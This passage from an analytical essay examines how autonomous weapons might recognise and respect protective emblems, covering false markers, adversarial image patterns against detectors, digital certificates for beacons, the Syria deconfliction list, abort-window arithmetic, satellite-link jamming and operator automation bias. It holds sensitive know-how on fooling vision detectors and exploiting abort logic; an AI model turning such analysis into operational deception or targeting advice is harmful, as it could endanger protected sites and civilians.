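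Galliott and Scholz partly address this with a rule that the weapon ignores markers the planners already know about. If the planners in the example had spotted 80% of the false markers and loaded them all correctly, the number of alarms would fall from 579 to about 199, and the share of lawful attacks lost from 5.7% to 1.9%. The remaining 20% are still a problem because an enemy can put up a marker after the last reconnaissance picture, and the weapon cannot distinguish it from a cross that a medical team painted that morning.

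Galliott and Scholz also argue that misuse leaves evidence. Analysts can read the weapon's log and check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and wide-area surveillance could look for further attempts because the emblem is so distinctive. This could deter an enemy that fears exposure for perfidy, the legal term for some deceptions of this kind. But the evidence arrives after the abort, so the deception still works at least once. A weapon that destroys itself also destroys its log unless it transmits the data first, and Hinck and colleagues expect drones to have limited communications. Checking with the Red Cross wouldn't always settle the matter, because its records can be out of date too.

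Galliott and Scholz treat direct interference less carefully. They argue that if the people at the target attack the weapon's seeker in self-defence, they are not behaving as a humanitarian site would, so the weapon doesn't need the function. That holds for an isolated target. In a town, the interference may come from an air-defence unit several streets from a hospital, and the hospital's staff may know nothing about it. Hinck and colleagues treat deliberate blocking of a beacon as a danger to the hospital, which seems right.

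### Images that fool the software

Galliott and Scholz's last reply concerns adversarial images, which are patterns designed to make image-recognition software make mistakes. They consider a red cross that the weapon recognises but people can't see, which would protect a military target. They also consider markings on a real emblem that look like ordinary wear but stop the weapon from recognising the emblem, which would expose a hospital to attack.

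Galliott and Scholz base their reassurance on the difference between classifiers and detectors. A classifier labels a picture of one object, while a detector must first find the object in a whole scene. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that a classifier labelled every one as a speed-limit sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues then showed the altered signs to a detector, which recognised them as stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz think the classifier failed partly because the experimenters had cropped the pictures perfectly by hand. They found it difficult to imagine a pattern that would defeat a detector at every angle, range and light level, though they asked for more research.

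Later experiments give them some support. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published techniques for hiding road signs on four car models sold in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and technique, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But against certain functions of certain cars, the techniques worked every time. When Wang and colleagues reproduced three of the techniques under the original conditions, against the research software they were designed for, the success rates were between 60.5% and 98.7%.

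Traffic-sign software of this kind uses detectors, so detectors are not immune. The low success rate on commercial cars is probably due more to secrecy, since manufacturers don't publish their software and the patterns came from experiments on other models. Galliott and Scholz also propose global open access to the code and training data for MinAI, so that researchers can find its weaknesses and poorer countries can afford it. But open access would give anyone trying to deceive the system the knowledge that was missing in the car tests. Researchers might find flaws sooner, but that only helps if armies then update the weapons they already have in storage.

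Two studies from 2026 tested detection from above, which is closer to a weapon's view. In one of them, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. They printed patterns, used them on three cars and filmed the cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between roughly 20% and 75% of its normal level. They tested only one detector, an older design called YOLOv3, and the small number of cars and places limits how far the result applies to other conditions.

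In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found no reliable effect of this kind. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances equivalent to heights of about 20 to 49 metres for a full-sized vehicle. In 21 pairs of photographs with and without the decal, the decal never made the detector lose the vehicle. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, a rate at which 21 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Their simulations had predicted 12.1%, so the experiment could not show that printing ruins the effect. They make no claim about full-sized vehicles outdoors.

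The two results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. A detector can lose a quarter of its confidence in a vehicle and still report it. Shrestha and colleagues also found that between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors in their simulations came from having any object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. The simulated success rate against software that labels every pixel of an image also fell with height, from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

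A missile would need to recognise an emblem from a kilometre or more, where its camera would blur fine patterns away. A drone hovering at 50 metres is more exposed to such patterns. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to make them work without knowledge of the specific system under attack, by designing them against four detectors and testing them on others, but its simulated cameras were also only 5 to 40 metres away. All of these experiments used vehicles or road signs, so we don't yet know how well an emblem detector would resist.

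The difficulty of hiding or faking an emblem also depends on how the weapon combines detections from successive images. Wang and colleagues noticed that commercial cars remember a detected sign until they pass it. A pattern that hides a sign therefore has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. They proved that under this rule hiding is at least as hard as faking, and often much harder. The same would be true for a weapon that aborts after a single detection. With ten independent images, a pattern that hides an emblem in 90% of images would hide it throughout the approach only 35% of the time, and one that fakes an emblem in 10% of images would trigger an abort 65% of the time. Requiring several detections would make faking harder, but it would also make hiding easier and leave less time to abort.

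However, an enemy can fake a red cross with ordinary red paint, without a specially designed pattern. Detectors may be harder to fool than classifiers, but that does not help when an enemy displays an accurate emblem on a building not entitled to it. Invisible emblems would add another danger, because a person checking the weapon's images would see an ordinary roof and might approve the attack or blame a software fault.

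Hinck and colleagues warn that someone could slip manipulated pictures into the training data of software that recognises wounded or surrendering people, leaving gaps in the protection it gives them. Fighters could also work out which postures the software treats as harmless and practise them. Hinck and colleagues suggest training the software against a second program that generates deceptive images, which should help with deceptions that resemble the ones in training.

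### Certificates and who would issue them

Unlike paint, an active marker such as a beacon can transmit proof of its identity, which helps guard against false markers. Hinck and colleagues propose digital certificates, which web browsers use to check a site's identity. A certificate is a small file that links a name to a cryptographic key. A trusted organisation signs the file, and anyone with that organisation's public key can detect a forgery or a later change.

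To certify a hospital, an issuer could check it and sign a certificate containing its position and public key. The hospital would keep the matching private key secret and use it to sign its beacon's messages. An approaching weapon would check the issuer's signature on the certificate and then the hospital's signature on the message. It could do both without a radio link to its operators, as long as it carried the issuer's public key. The messages should include the time and position, so that a recording from a real hospital can't be reused to protect an ammunition store. Hinck and colleagues reject a simple database lookup of the kind airlines use for tickets because it doesn't identify who is presenting the code. Their scheme authenticates messages without encrypting them, which avoids conflict with rules that require some protected parties, such as hospital ships, to communicate openly.

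The issuer could also revoke a certificate by publishing a signed statement. A missile can load the current list of revocations before launch, and the list will still be nearly up to date 45 minutes later. A munition that has spent a year in storage without an update may still accept certificates that have since been revoked. Hinck and colleagues value revocation as a punishment and suggest that an issuer could even revoke every emblem belonging to an offending faction. That would be a strong deterrent, but patients in the faction's genuine hospitals would lose the emblem's protection.

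Size is a practical obstacle. A certificate in the usual web format, X.509, takes up one to two kilobytes. By Hinck and colleagues' figures, a passive radio tag holds one kilobyte and a QR code holds two, so a certificate may not fit on a tag and could fill an entire QR code. A QR code that holds two kilobytes is about 150 squares wide. With the missile camera assumed earlier, each pixel covers about 35 centimetres of ground at a distance of 1 kilometre. If every square must be two pixels across, the code would have to be more than 100 metres wide to be read from that distance.

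Radio works much better for this. Even a very slow link of 1,000 bits per second would send two kilobytes in about 16 seconds, while the missile flies 3.6 kilometres, and most modern links are far faster. Hinck and colleagues suggest compressing the certificate or leaving parts out. Another option is to store the certificates in the weapon before launch, since those of 10,000 hospitals would take up only about 20 megabytes. The beacon would then send just an identifier and a short signature. If a hospital registered after the launch, its beacon would still have to send the full certificate.

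If the weapon aborts whenever it detects a painted red cross, an enemy can protect a military target by painting one on it, and certificates don't prevent this. A weapon that aborts only for certified beacons will attack hospitals that have no beacon, which are likely to be the poorest and newest ones. A certificate also proves only that an issuer approved the site at some point, and someone may have moved a command post into the basement since then.

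Hinck and colleagues prefer to have a central, neutral body issue emblems, and they name the ICRC, which already plays that role for the traditional emblem. They also mention the United Nations as a place where hostile parties could reach agreement. They considered a blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls, but judged it complex and prone to error. Even with a blockchain, the warring parties would still have to agree on who may add or revoke an emblem.

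The ICRC is a sensible candidate, but the job would make it harder for the organization to stay neutral, because it would have to rule on accusations of misuse from both sides while depending on both for access to prisoners and the wounded. It would also have to inspect sites in territory it may be unable to enter. The technical side looks easier. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), research inspired by the ICRC's digital emblem project, includes a working prototype and computer-assisted security proofs for emblems on computer networks.

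### Hospitals on a list in Syria

An attacker who wants to hit hospitals can also use a reliable marker to find them. In 2014 the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, set up a "deconfliction" system in Syria to keep military operations away from aid workers and medical sites. Aid organisations could volunteer the coordinates of their facilities, which OCHA passed to the US-led coalition, Turkey and Russia. OCHA expected Russia to share them with the Syrian government.

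After attacks on several of these facilities in 2019, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a board of inquiry. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces parts of the official summary of the board's report, which covered seven incidents. OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for a child protection centre in Ariha in September 2018 and for a health centre in Rakaya in January 2019. On 3 May 2019 an explosion about 15 metres from the health centre wrecked its entrance and put it out of service. In July 2019 an air strike brought down the façade of the child protection centre. The board thought it "highly probable" that the Syrian government had carried out the Rakaya strike, and that the government, its allies or both had carried out the one in Ariha, but it lacked the evidence for a conclusive finding in either case.

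According to BBC's *Syria War*, the board found it highly probable that government forces had attacked four sites, three of which were on the list. UN News (2020) reported that Guterres concluded the parties had failed in their legal duty to avoid attacks on listed hospitals and other civilian facilities. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* describes critics' complaints that the board had not held Russia definitively responsible for any of the attacks, despite strong evidence of its involvement.

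These cases show that being on the list did not protect a hospital, but not that anyone used the list to choose targets. Local people and surveillance aircraft could also have revealed where the hospitals were, and the board could not establish whether the Syrian government had ever received the coordinates. In another incident, shells killed 11 people in a refugee camp near Aleppo. The board thought opposition fighters were probably responsible, and it had no information that they had been told about the listing. To find out whether the list increased the danger, investigators would have to compare attacks on listed hospitals with attacks on similar unlisted ones, which they can't do with seven selected incidents. The suspicion was a problem even without proof, because the attacks on listed sites made aid organisations lose confidence in the system.

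Syria also shows how hard an issuer's job would be. At the time of the attacks, OCHA forwarded coordinates without checking them. In July 2019 the Syrian ambassador to the UN claimed that terrorist groups had overrun every health facility in Idlib province and turned them into military posts, prisons and weapons stores. The board found no evidence of this at Rakaya, where the centre had been treating patients. An issuer that revoked certificates whenever a government made such an accusation would have removed protection from every hospital in the province.

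The board recommended that OCHA notify all parties to the conflict directly, including the Syrian government, and always ask them to confirm receipt. It allowed one exception, in which an aid organisation could formally ask OCHA to withhold a site's details from a particular party for security reasons. Unlike a list, an open beacon cannot be withheld from one party, because any force within range can receive it.

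## How much time there is to abort

Even a genuine marker on a genuine hospital can't stop an attack if the weapon recognises it too late. The length of the abort window depends on how far away the weapon is when it recognises the marker, how close it can get before an abort no longer spares the site, and how fast it flies:

abort window = (recognition distance − shortest abort distance) ÷ speed

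The formula includes a shortest abort distance because a missile 50 metres from a roof can no longer avoid hitting it. Suppose a missile flying at 240 metres per second aborts by turning away. If it can accelerate sideways at five times the acceleration of gravity, it needs about two seconds to shift its path by 100 metres, and it flies 485 metres forward in that time. A shortest abort distance of 500 metres is therefore reasonable for this missile, though a miss of 100 metres might not be enough with a large warhead. A missile that self-destructs also needs some distance, because its fragments keep flying forward.

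The formula assumes that the missile flies straight at the marker, at a constant speed and with a clear view. If hills or buildings hide the roof until late in the approach, the recognition distance can't be greater than the distance at which the roof comes into view, however good the camera is.

### A worked example

Suppose this missile recognises a painted cross from 3 kilometres away. It has 2,500 metres left in which to abort, which takes it 10.4 seconds. If it sends an abort request, all of the following has to fit into that time (these figures are assumptions too):

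- 1 second to detect the cross in enough images to rule out a fluke
- 0.6 seconds to send the request
- 10 seconds for a person to look at the picture and decide
- 0.6 seconds to send the answer
- 1 second for the missile to react

The total is 13.2 seconds, so the request fails. The answer would reach the missile when it was 72 metres from the roof, too close to react before impact. For the request to succeed, the missile would have to recognise the cross from about 3.7 kilometres away (500 metres plus the distance it flies in 13.2 seconds).

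A slower missile could abort in time from 3 kilometres if it flew no faster than about 189 metres per second. Russia's Banderol, a small missile launched from a drone, flies at 650 kilometres an hour (about 181 metres per second), according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine hit ground-control station for rare drone that fires Russia's Banderol* (2026). With the other assumptions unchanged, it would have 13.8 seconds and would abort with 0.6 seconds to spare.

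But 3 kilometres is optimistic for a painted emblem, since Cauderay's observers could no longer recognise a 5-metre flag at that distance. If the missile recognises the cross only at 1 kilometre, the Banderol has 2.8 seconds and the faster missile has 2.1, too little time for an operator to answer. An automatic abort would still barely work, because it needs only one second for detection and one for reaction. The faster missile could therefore be as close as 980 metres from the roof when it recognises the cross and still abort.

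If the missile can receive a beacon from 30 kilometres away, the window grows to about 123 seconds. The operator could then take almost two minutes to decide, unless the missile has to wait for a radio tag to confirm the marker at close range.

The 10 seconds allowed for the person to decide should also not be an average. If half of all decisions take longer than that, half the answers would arrive too late for a 13.2-second window. To get nine answers out of ten in time, a designer might have to allow 20 seconds, and the missile would then have to recognise the marker from about 6.1 kilometres away.

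### Faster and slower weapons

The next table applies the same steps to a slow loitering munition and a supersonic missile, using assumed values for all inputs. The supersonic missile has the same maximum sideways acceleration as the slower one, so it also needs two seconds to shift its path by 100 metres, but it flies 1.6 kilometres in that time.

| Weapon and marker | Speed | Recognised at | Must abort by | Abort window | Abort request (13.2 s) | Automatic abort (2 s) |
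|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition, painted cross | 30 m/s | 1 km | 100 m | 30 s | In time | In time |
| Cruise missile, painted cross | 240 m/s | 3 km | 500 m | 10.4 s | Too late | In time |
| Cruise missile, beacon | 240 m/s | 30 km | 500 m | 123 s | In time | In time |
| Supersonic missile, painted cross | 800 m/s | 3 km | 1.6 km | 1.8 s | Too late | Too late |
| Supersonic missile, beacon | 800 m/s | 30 km | 1.6 km | 36 s | In time | In time |

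A faster missile leaves less time to abort because it covers the remaining distance sooner and has to start its turn further away. The supersonic missile would have to recognise a painted cross from about 12 kilometres away to leave time for a request. The loitering munition needs only about 500 metres, and if 30 seconds is too short, it can usually circle while it waits.

### Where link delay comes from

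Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and light in a glass fibre about 200, so distance sets a minimum delay for any link. The next table gives that minimum for a message and its reply over some assumed paths.

| Link | Assumed path | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | 20 km of cable | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Line-of-sight radio | 100 km | 0.7 milliseconds |
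| Low satellite | 550 km overhead | 7 milliseconds |
| Geostationary satellite | 36,000 km overhead | 480 milliseconds |

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, which makes it easy to aim an antenna at, but it has to orbit so high that signals are delayed. Low satellites avoid most of that delay, though a ground terminal has to switch from one to another as they pass.

Real links take longer than the minimum. *StarRTT* (2026) reports that round trips over Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites, averaged about 35 milliseconds within reach of ground stations in Japan. The average rose above 40 milliseconds where the data had probably passed between satellites before reaching the ground. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025), which measured the link from airliners, gives queues at the satellites and delays in scheduling and routing as possible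 reasons for the extra time.

The route on the ground can affect the delay more than the satellites do. From Oulu, in northern Finland, the median round trip to a server in Helsinki was 15 milliseconds over the ordinary ground network and 85 over Starlink, according to *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025). The Starlink terminal in Oulu used ground stations in Germany and Belgium, so even a message to a server in Oulu went to Frankfurt by satellite and came back by cable. A military user whose ground station was far out of the way would have the same problem.

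Starlink's delay also spikes when the network hands terminals over, on a 15-second cycle (*Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks*, 2026). An abort window of 10.4 seconds has about a 70% chance of containing one of these spikes, but the spike matters only if a message is in transit at the time. Even a spike of ten times the usual delay would add about a third of a second.

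The 0.6 seconds assumed for each message is therefore much longer than a Starlink signal takes. It is about right for a 50-kilobyte picture sent through a geostationary satellite at a million bits per second, which takes 0.4 seconds to transmit and 0.24 seconds to travel. At a tenth of that data rate, transmission alone would take 4 seconds, so a smaller picture would reduce the delay more than a lower satellite would.

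Usually, though, the person's decision takes most of the time. In the example, it takes 10 of the 13.2 seconds. Even if both messages arrived instantly, the total would be 12 seconds, which is too long for the painted cross. If the person decided in 7 seconds, the request would succeed over the slow link.

### When there is no link

A slow link is a minor problem when the weapon recognises the marker early. If the missile detects the beacon at 30 kilometres, each message could take 55 seconds and the missile would still abort in time. But without a link, an abort request fails no matter how early the weapon recognises the marker.

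The weapon may be out of radio range. A ship with an antenna 25 metres above the water loses direct contact with a missile flying at 50 metres when the missile is about 50 kilometres away, according to the radio horizon approximation used earlier. The warehouse in the first example was 600 kilometres inland. The ship would need a satellite or one or more aircraft to relay its messages to a missile there.

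Fibre-optic cable has no such horizon, and radio jamming does not affect it, so some drones trail a cable, though its length limits their range. According to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, both sides in Ukraine adopted cables to get around jamming, and work on countermeasures was already under way.

Satellite links let crews control drones at long range, but Russia may have found a way to disrupt them. Hunder reported for Reuters from southern Ukraine in July 2026 that crews used Starlink to fly most of Ukraine's "mid-strike" missions, which hit targets dozens of kilometres behind the front. People had considered Starlink largely immune to jamming, but Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said Russia had begun to deploy a jammer that could destabilise the connection over about 20 square kilometres. Ukraine had detected about ten of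 these jammers. Reuters couldn't independently verify Russia's methods, though one crew commander said his drones flew without problems as soon as his unit had destroyed a jammer.

If the twenty square kilometres form a circle, its radius is about 2.5 kilometres. A jammer next to the target would therefore cover nearly all of the distance over which a camera could recognise a painted cross. The missile in the worked example would recognise the cross at 3 kilometres and enter the circle about two seconds later. That is just long enough to detect the cross and send the request, but if the jammer could break the missile's link, the answer would never arrive. If the missile instead detected a beacon at 30 kilometres, the whole exchange could be over before it reached the circle. Early recognition therefore gives the person more time and moves the exchange to a place where the link still works.

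Weapons also lose contact because of how they fly. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* retells a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said operators often lose the signal shortly before impact because of Russian jamming. The article adds that abrupt manoeuvres or steep dives can make a drone's Starlink antenna lose the satellites. A steep dive gives a camera the best view of an emblem on a roof, so the manoeuvre that makes the emblem easier to recognise may also prevent the weapon from sending an operator a query about it.

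Sometimes the network fails by itself. In July 2025 an internal software failure caused a worldwide Starlink outage. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down "across the entire front", and the outage lasted until about 1:05 a.m., according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Crews continued combat missions without a video feed. For nearly two and a half hours, abort requests sent over Starlink would not have got through, and at least some of the attacks would have gone ahead.

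### Links that somebody switches off

The company or government that controls a network can also decide where a terminal works and how fast it can be moving. This control hurt Russia in early 2026. Since late 2025, Russian units had been posting videos of drones striking 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. Crews could control such drones live over Starlink terminals that Russia had obtained illegally. According to The Insider's *No connection* (2026), Ukraine and SpaceX responded by first blocking the signal for terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour and then disconnecting every terminal that Ukraine had not registered.

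Russia has begun to launch its own satellites, called Rassvet, but they have been a poor substitute. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cites reports that 12 of them connected ground terminals over Ukraine for up to an hour and a half a day, or about 6% of the time. An army could time a planned strike for one of these periods, but not a strike on a target that might drive away.

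In October 2026 Ukraine had the same problem. Its terminals on both Starlink and Starshield, the military version of the service, began losing their connection at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) dates the first reports to 13 and 14 October. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry said that both systems worked again at more than 400 kilometres an hour. But Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026) reproduces a statement of 12 November in which President Volodymyr Zelensky said Starshield had a systematic limit of 161 kilometres an hour along the entire front.

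*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that, according to Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed a technical problem. He didn't believe it. A cut-off at exactly 100 miles an hour does look more like a setting than a fault. *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (Sega, 2026) reports that during the October restrictions, Zelensky said specialists had tested terminals at 180 kilometres an hour in the European Union without losing the connection. It is still unclear who ordered the limit. In the latest account, *Zelenski poinformował o pozytywnych sygnałach ze strony USA w sprawie Starshield* (UA.News), Zelensky said service was back to normal over Ukrainian-controlled territory but still restricted over occupied territory, where most of Ukraine's mid-range strikes land.

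A speed limit of this kind is especially bad for abort requests because it disconnects operators from the weapons that have the least time to abort. Drones that fly at 160 kilometres an hour or slower keep their operators. At 160 kilometres an hour, a drone with the loitering munition's camera would have about 20 seconds to abort, which is enough for a request. The cruise missile in the example flies more than five times as fast and would lose its operator. Russian jet drones such as the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which fly at about 330 to 600 kilometres an hour according to Sega, would also lose theirs if they relied on such a link. Ukrainian crews could keep control by flying more slowly, but according to Cook this would halve the top speed of some of their most-used drones, and slower drones are presumably easier to shoot down.

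Other weapons have no link because their operators lack permission to use one in the target's country. In August 2026 Ukraine still didn't have Elon Musk's permission to use Starlink across the Russian border, so a strike deep inside Russia had to do without it even if nobody jammed the signal. Mykhailo Fedorov, the dismissed defence minister, said he had made little headway in persuading Musk, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026).

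### Guidance for the last stretch

An army that expects to lose its link to a weapon can cancel the attack or build a weapon that can finish it without an operator. Disruptions to Starshield forced Ukraine's military to cancel some planned missions and caused it to lose more drones, two sources in the military leadership told ISW, according to UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian*. But many of Ukraine's drones can already complete an attack without their operator.

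In the usual function, which Zhluktenko calls "target lock", a person finds and marks the target on the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it. If jamming cuts the satellite navigation, the video or the control link during the final approach, the drone carries on to the target. It is still not an autonomous weapon system by the ICRC's definition. But once the link is gone, an abort command can't reach the drone, and the person who marked the target can't see whether an ambulance has pulled up next to it.

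Armies have a strong military reason to use drones that can finish an attack without a signal. The software takes over for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, as Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* explains. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of attacks that succeed "from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent", as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies published her study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, in March 2025. These percentages measure whether drones hit what their operators wanted to hit, not whether the target was lawful. Still, an improvement of that size makes it very unlikely that armies will return to weapons that abort whenever the signal drops.

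In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that an operator could guide a drone to the right area and that, if contact was lost, the drone could then search for and identify a target independently. Such a drone would meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The expert thought the operator would remain necessary for some time, because a drone that flew 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and endanger civilians.

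In late 2025 a pro-Kremlin blogger claimed that Russian developers had given the Geran-2, a long-range attack drone, communications that let crews pilot it in real time, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025). If the claim is true, a person could call off a type of weapon that previously could not be called off after launch. Cheap satellite terminals let people control weapons from much farther away, but they help less in the last kilometre or two, where jamming and steep dives interrupt the connection and a camera is most likely to recognise an emblem.

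### Weapons that nobody can reach

The case for an automatic abort is therefore strongest for weapons that a person can't reach in time, either because they are too fast or because they have no working link. These conditions tend to occur together because armies use fast, long-range weapons against distant, defended targets, where direct radio doesn't reach and the enemy has reason to install jammers. Hospitals are usually in towns, and Hunder's sources said that Russia had put its jammers near towns and military facilities.

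An abort request, by contrast, works best on a slow drone with a good link. Its operator is often already watching the video and could notice the emblem without a request. A request may still help, since the operators who struck the World Central Kitchen convoy were watching it when they attacked. But the request adds a second check to the operator's own, whereas an automatic abort may be the only check left on a missile in its last three kilometres.

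Drones with target lock already carry much of what an automatic abort needs: a camera, a processor and software that follows objects in the picture. According to CSIS, such software now recognises targets in combat from an average of 1 kilometre away, up from 300 metres, and from up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. These figures are for military equipment, and an emblem may be easier or harder to recognise than a tank. A drone flying at 50 metres per second that recognised an emblem at 1 kilometre and had to abort by 100 metres would have 18 seconds to complete an abort that takes two. At the old range of 300 metres it would have four seconds, which is still enough, so lack of time does not prevent an automatic abort on these drones.

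The obstacles to an automatic abort are lost hits and false alarms rather than a lack of time. Armies added target lock because it increased the number of hits, and an automatic abort can only reduce that number. An operator with a working link could overrule a false alarm, but if a drone has lost its link and mistakes a red shop sign for a protected marker, it will abandon a lawful attack.

Deception is a harder problem, as the war in Ukraine shows. Ukrainian commanders told Hunder that they had hit water tankers full of petrol and repainted milk trucks full of diesel. An automatic abort limited to the recognised emblems would have ignored both. But an army that repaints milk trucks to hide diesel could paint a red cross on one if it learned that the cross made drones abort.

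Using an automatic abort only when there is no time to consult a person would limit these drawbacks. Hinck and colleagues fix the choice by type of weapon, but designers could instead have the weapon apply the formula in each encounter. When it recognises a marker, it can roughly estimate its speed and its distance from the target, and check whether its link is working. If the missile in the example receives a beacon 30 kilometres away and has a link, there is ample time to request a human decision. If the same missile recognises a painted cross at 3 kilometres, it should abort automatically. An enemy could still force an automatic abort by jamming the link near a false marker, so this rule would make mistaken aborts rarer but do little against deliberate deception.

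The weapon could also contact its operator once more before it reaches the area where jamming is likely. If it did so 5 kilometres from the target, the operator could check the target against new reports or an updated list of hospitals and order an abort if necessary. This would help if a warehouse had become a registered clinic since launch, but not if the only evidence was a cross that a medical team had painted that morning, because neither the operator nor the camera could make it out from that distance.

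Even with an automatic abort, the supersonic missile would have to recognise a painted cross from 3.2 kilometres away to abort in time. A good camera might manage this in clear weather, but in rain or at night, only a beacon or an up-to-date list could give the missile enough warning.

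## What the operator can notice and judge

In the ten seconds that the worked example allowed, the operator has to notice the request, understand the scene from a picture, and make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's permission. A perfect radio link can't make up for a failure in any of these steps.

Most research on noticing and understanding uses related tasks, such as redirecting missiles or identifying aircraft, so some results apply to abort requests better than others. Authority is harder to test in a laboratory, and the best evidence about it comes from attacks that went wrong.

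### Noticing a rare request

An operator who supervised ten attacks a day would spend most of the job waiting. At the alarm rates assumed earlier, the operator would receive a request about every nine days, and a real one about every fifteen weeks.

In one long simulation, people supervising a group of unmanned vehicles that needed little from them paid less attention to the task as the hours passed. But their performance was better in some ways and worse in others than in a busier experiment, and the people who performed best had paid more attention to the task.

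An abort request can come with a loud noise, so an operator at the desk will probably hear it even after a dull shift. The operator will find it harder to work out which missile sent it, what the missile was aimed at and what else is happening nearby. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, estimated that the time vehicles spent waiting for an operator to grasp the situation cut the number one person could control by 36%, even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions. An abort request is such an exception, so an army that planned on ten missiles per operator might have to settle for six.

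The US Navy faced a similar staffing question with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a person can redirect in flight. Cummings describes a two-screen simulation of the controller's job, with a map of the missiles and their targets on one screen. In a test of a similar simulation, 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and sent them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The results also suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than 70% of the time.

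This does not mean that one person can safely handle 12 missiles that send abort requests, because redirecting a missile is a different task and needn't happen in the last few seconds of flight. Whether an operator can keep up with abort requests depends on how many arrive together. With ten seconds per decision and the other delays assumed earlier, one operator could answer 11 requests in a row from cruise missiles that had all just detected beacons 30 kilometres away. The number falls to two for loitering munitions that had recognised painted crosses, and to zero for cruise missiles that had done the same.

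Simultaneous requests should be rare unless the enemy causes them. If 16 missiles arrive together and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two or more false requests is about 1%. But if half the targets carry false markers, seven or eight requests could appear at once. The enemy could then overload an operator who would have recognised each marker as false if the requests had come one at a time.

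### What a request should show

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Filling the Empty Box* that the operator of an autonomous weapon needs access to the machine's sources of information, in a form people can understand, and an explanation of why it suggests a particular action. They concede that the second requirement is difficult to meet with deep neural networks. That requirement should be easier to meet for an abort request than for target selection, because the software can outline the shape it has classified as a red cross and show it to the operator.

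For the missile approaching the warehouse, a request might contain the following:

| Part of the request | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| Picture | A close view of the roof and a wider view of the street |
| Marker | An outline around the shape, labelled "possible red cross" |
| Confidence | How many similar requests in the past were real |
| Reason for the target | "Weapons store; satellite picture 24 days old" |
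| Time left | Seconds until an answer comes too late |

The software's confidence figure could easily mislead the operator. It might be 95% because the shape closely resembles a red cross, but at the rates assumed earlier, only about one abort request in twelve would involve a real protected site. A record of past requests gives the operator a better idea of the odds, but it could also encourage the operator to dismiss every request. Training therefore also has to explain that aborting all twelve attacks would waste eleven weapons and spare one protected site.

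The operator can use the reason for the target to judge what might have changed. If the target was chosen from a satellite picture that is 24 days old, a medical team has had plenty of time to move in. Seeing the old picture beside the new one would help even more, and the operator's computer could store the old one before launch so that it wouldn't take up any of the radio link. The operator could then look for a red and white patch that wasn't there before, although a recently placed false marker would look just as new.

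The clock should count down to the operator's deadline for answering, not to impact. In the worked example with a painted cross, the picture reaches the operator about 11 seconds before the missile hits the roof, but the operator has to send an answer within about 7 seconds. If the clock started at 11 seconds, the operator could answer before it ran out and still be too late.

Seven seconds also leaves little time to read. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a 20-word explanation would take five of those seconds. The operator therefore has to rely mostly on the outline and the picture, and sometimes the picture doesn't help much. Enlarging a flag that is only 5 pixels high, as in the earlier example, adds no detail.

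### Following advice and rejecting it

Operators can show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft with some features hidden and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

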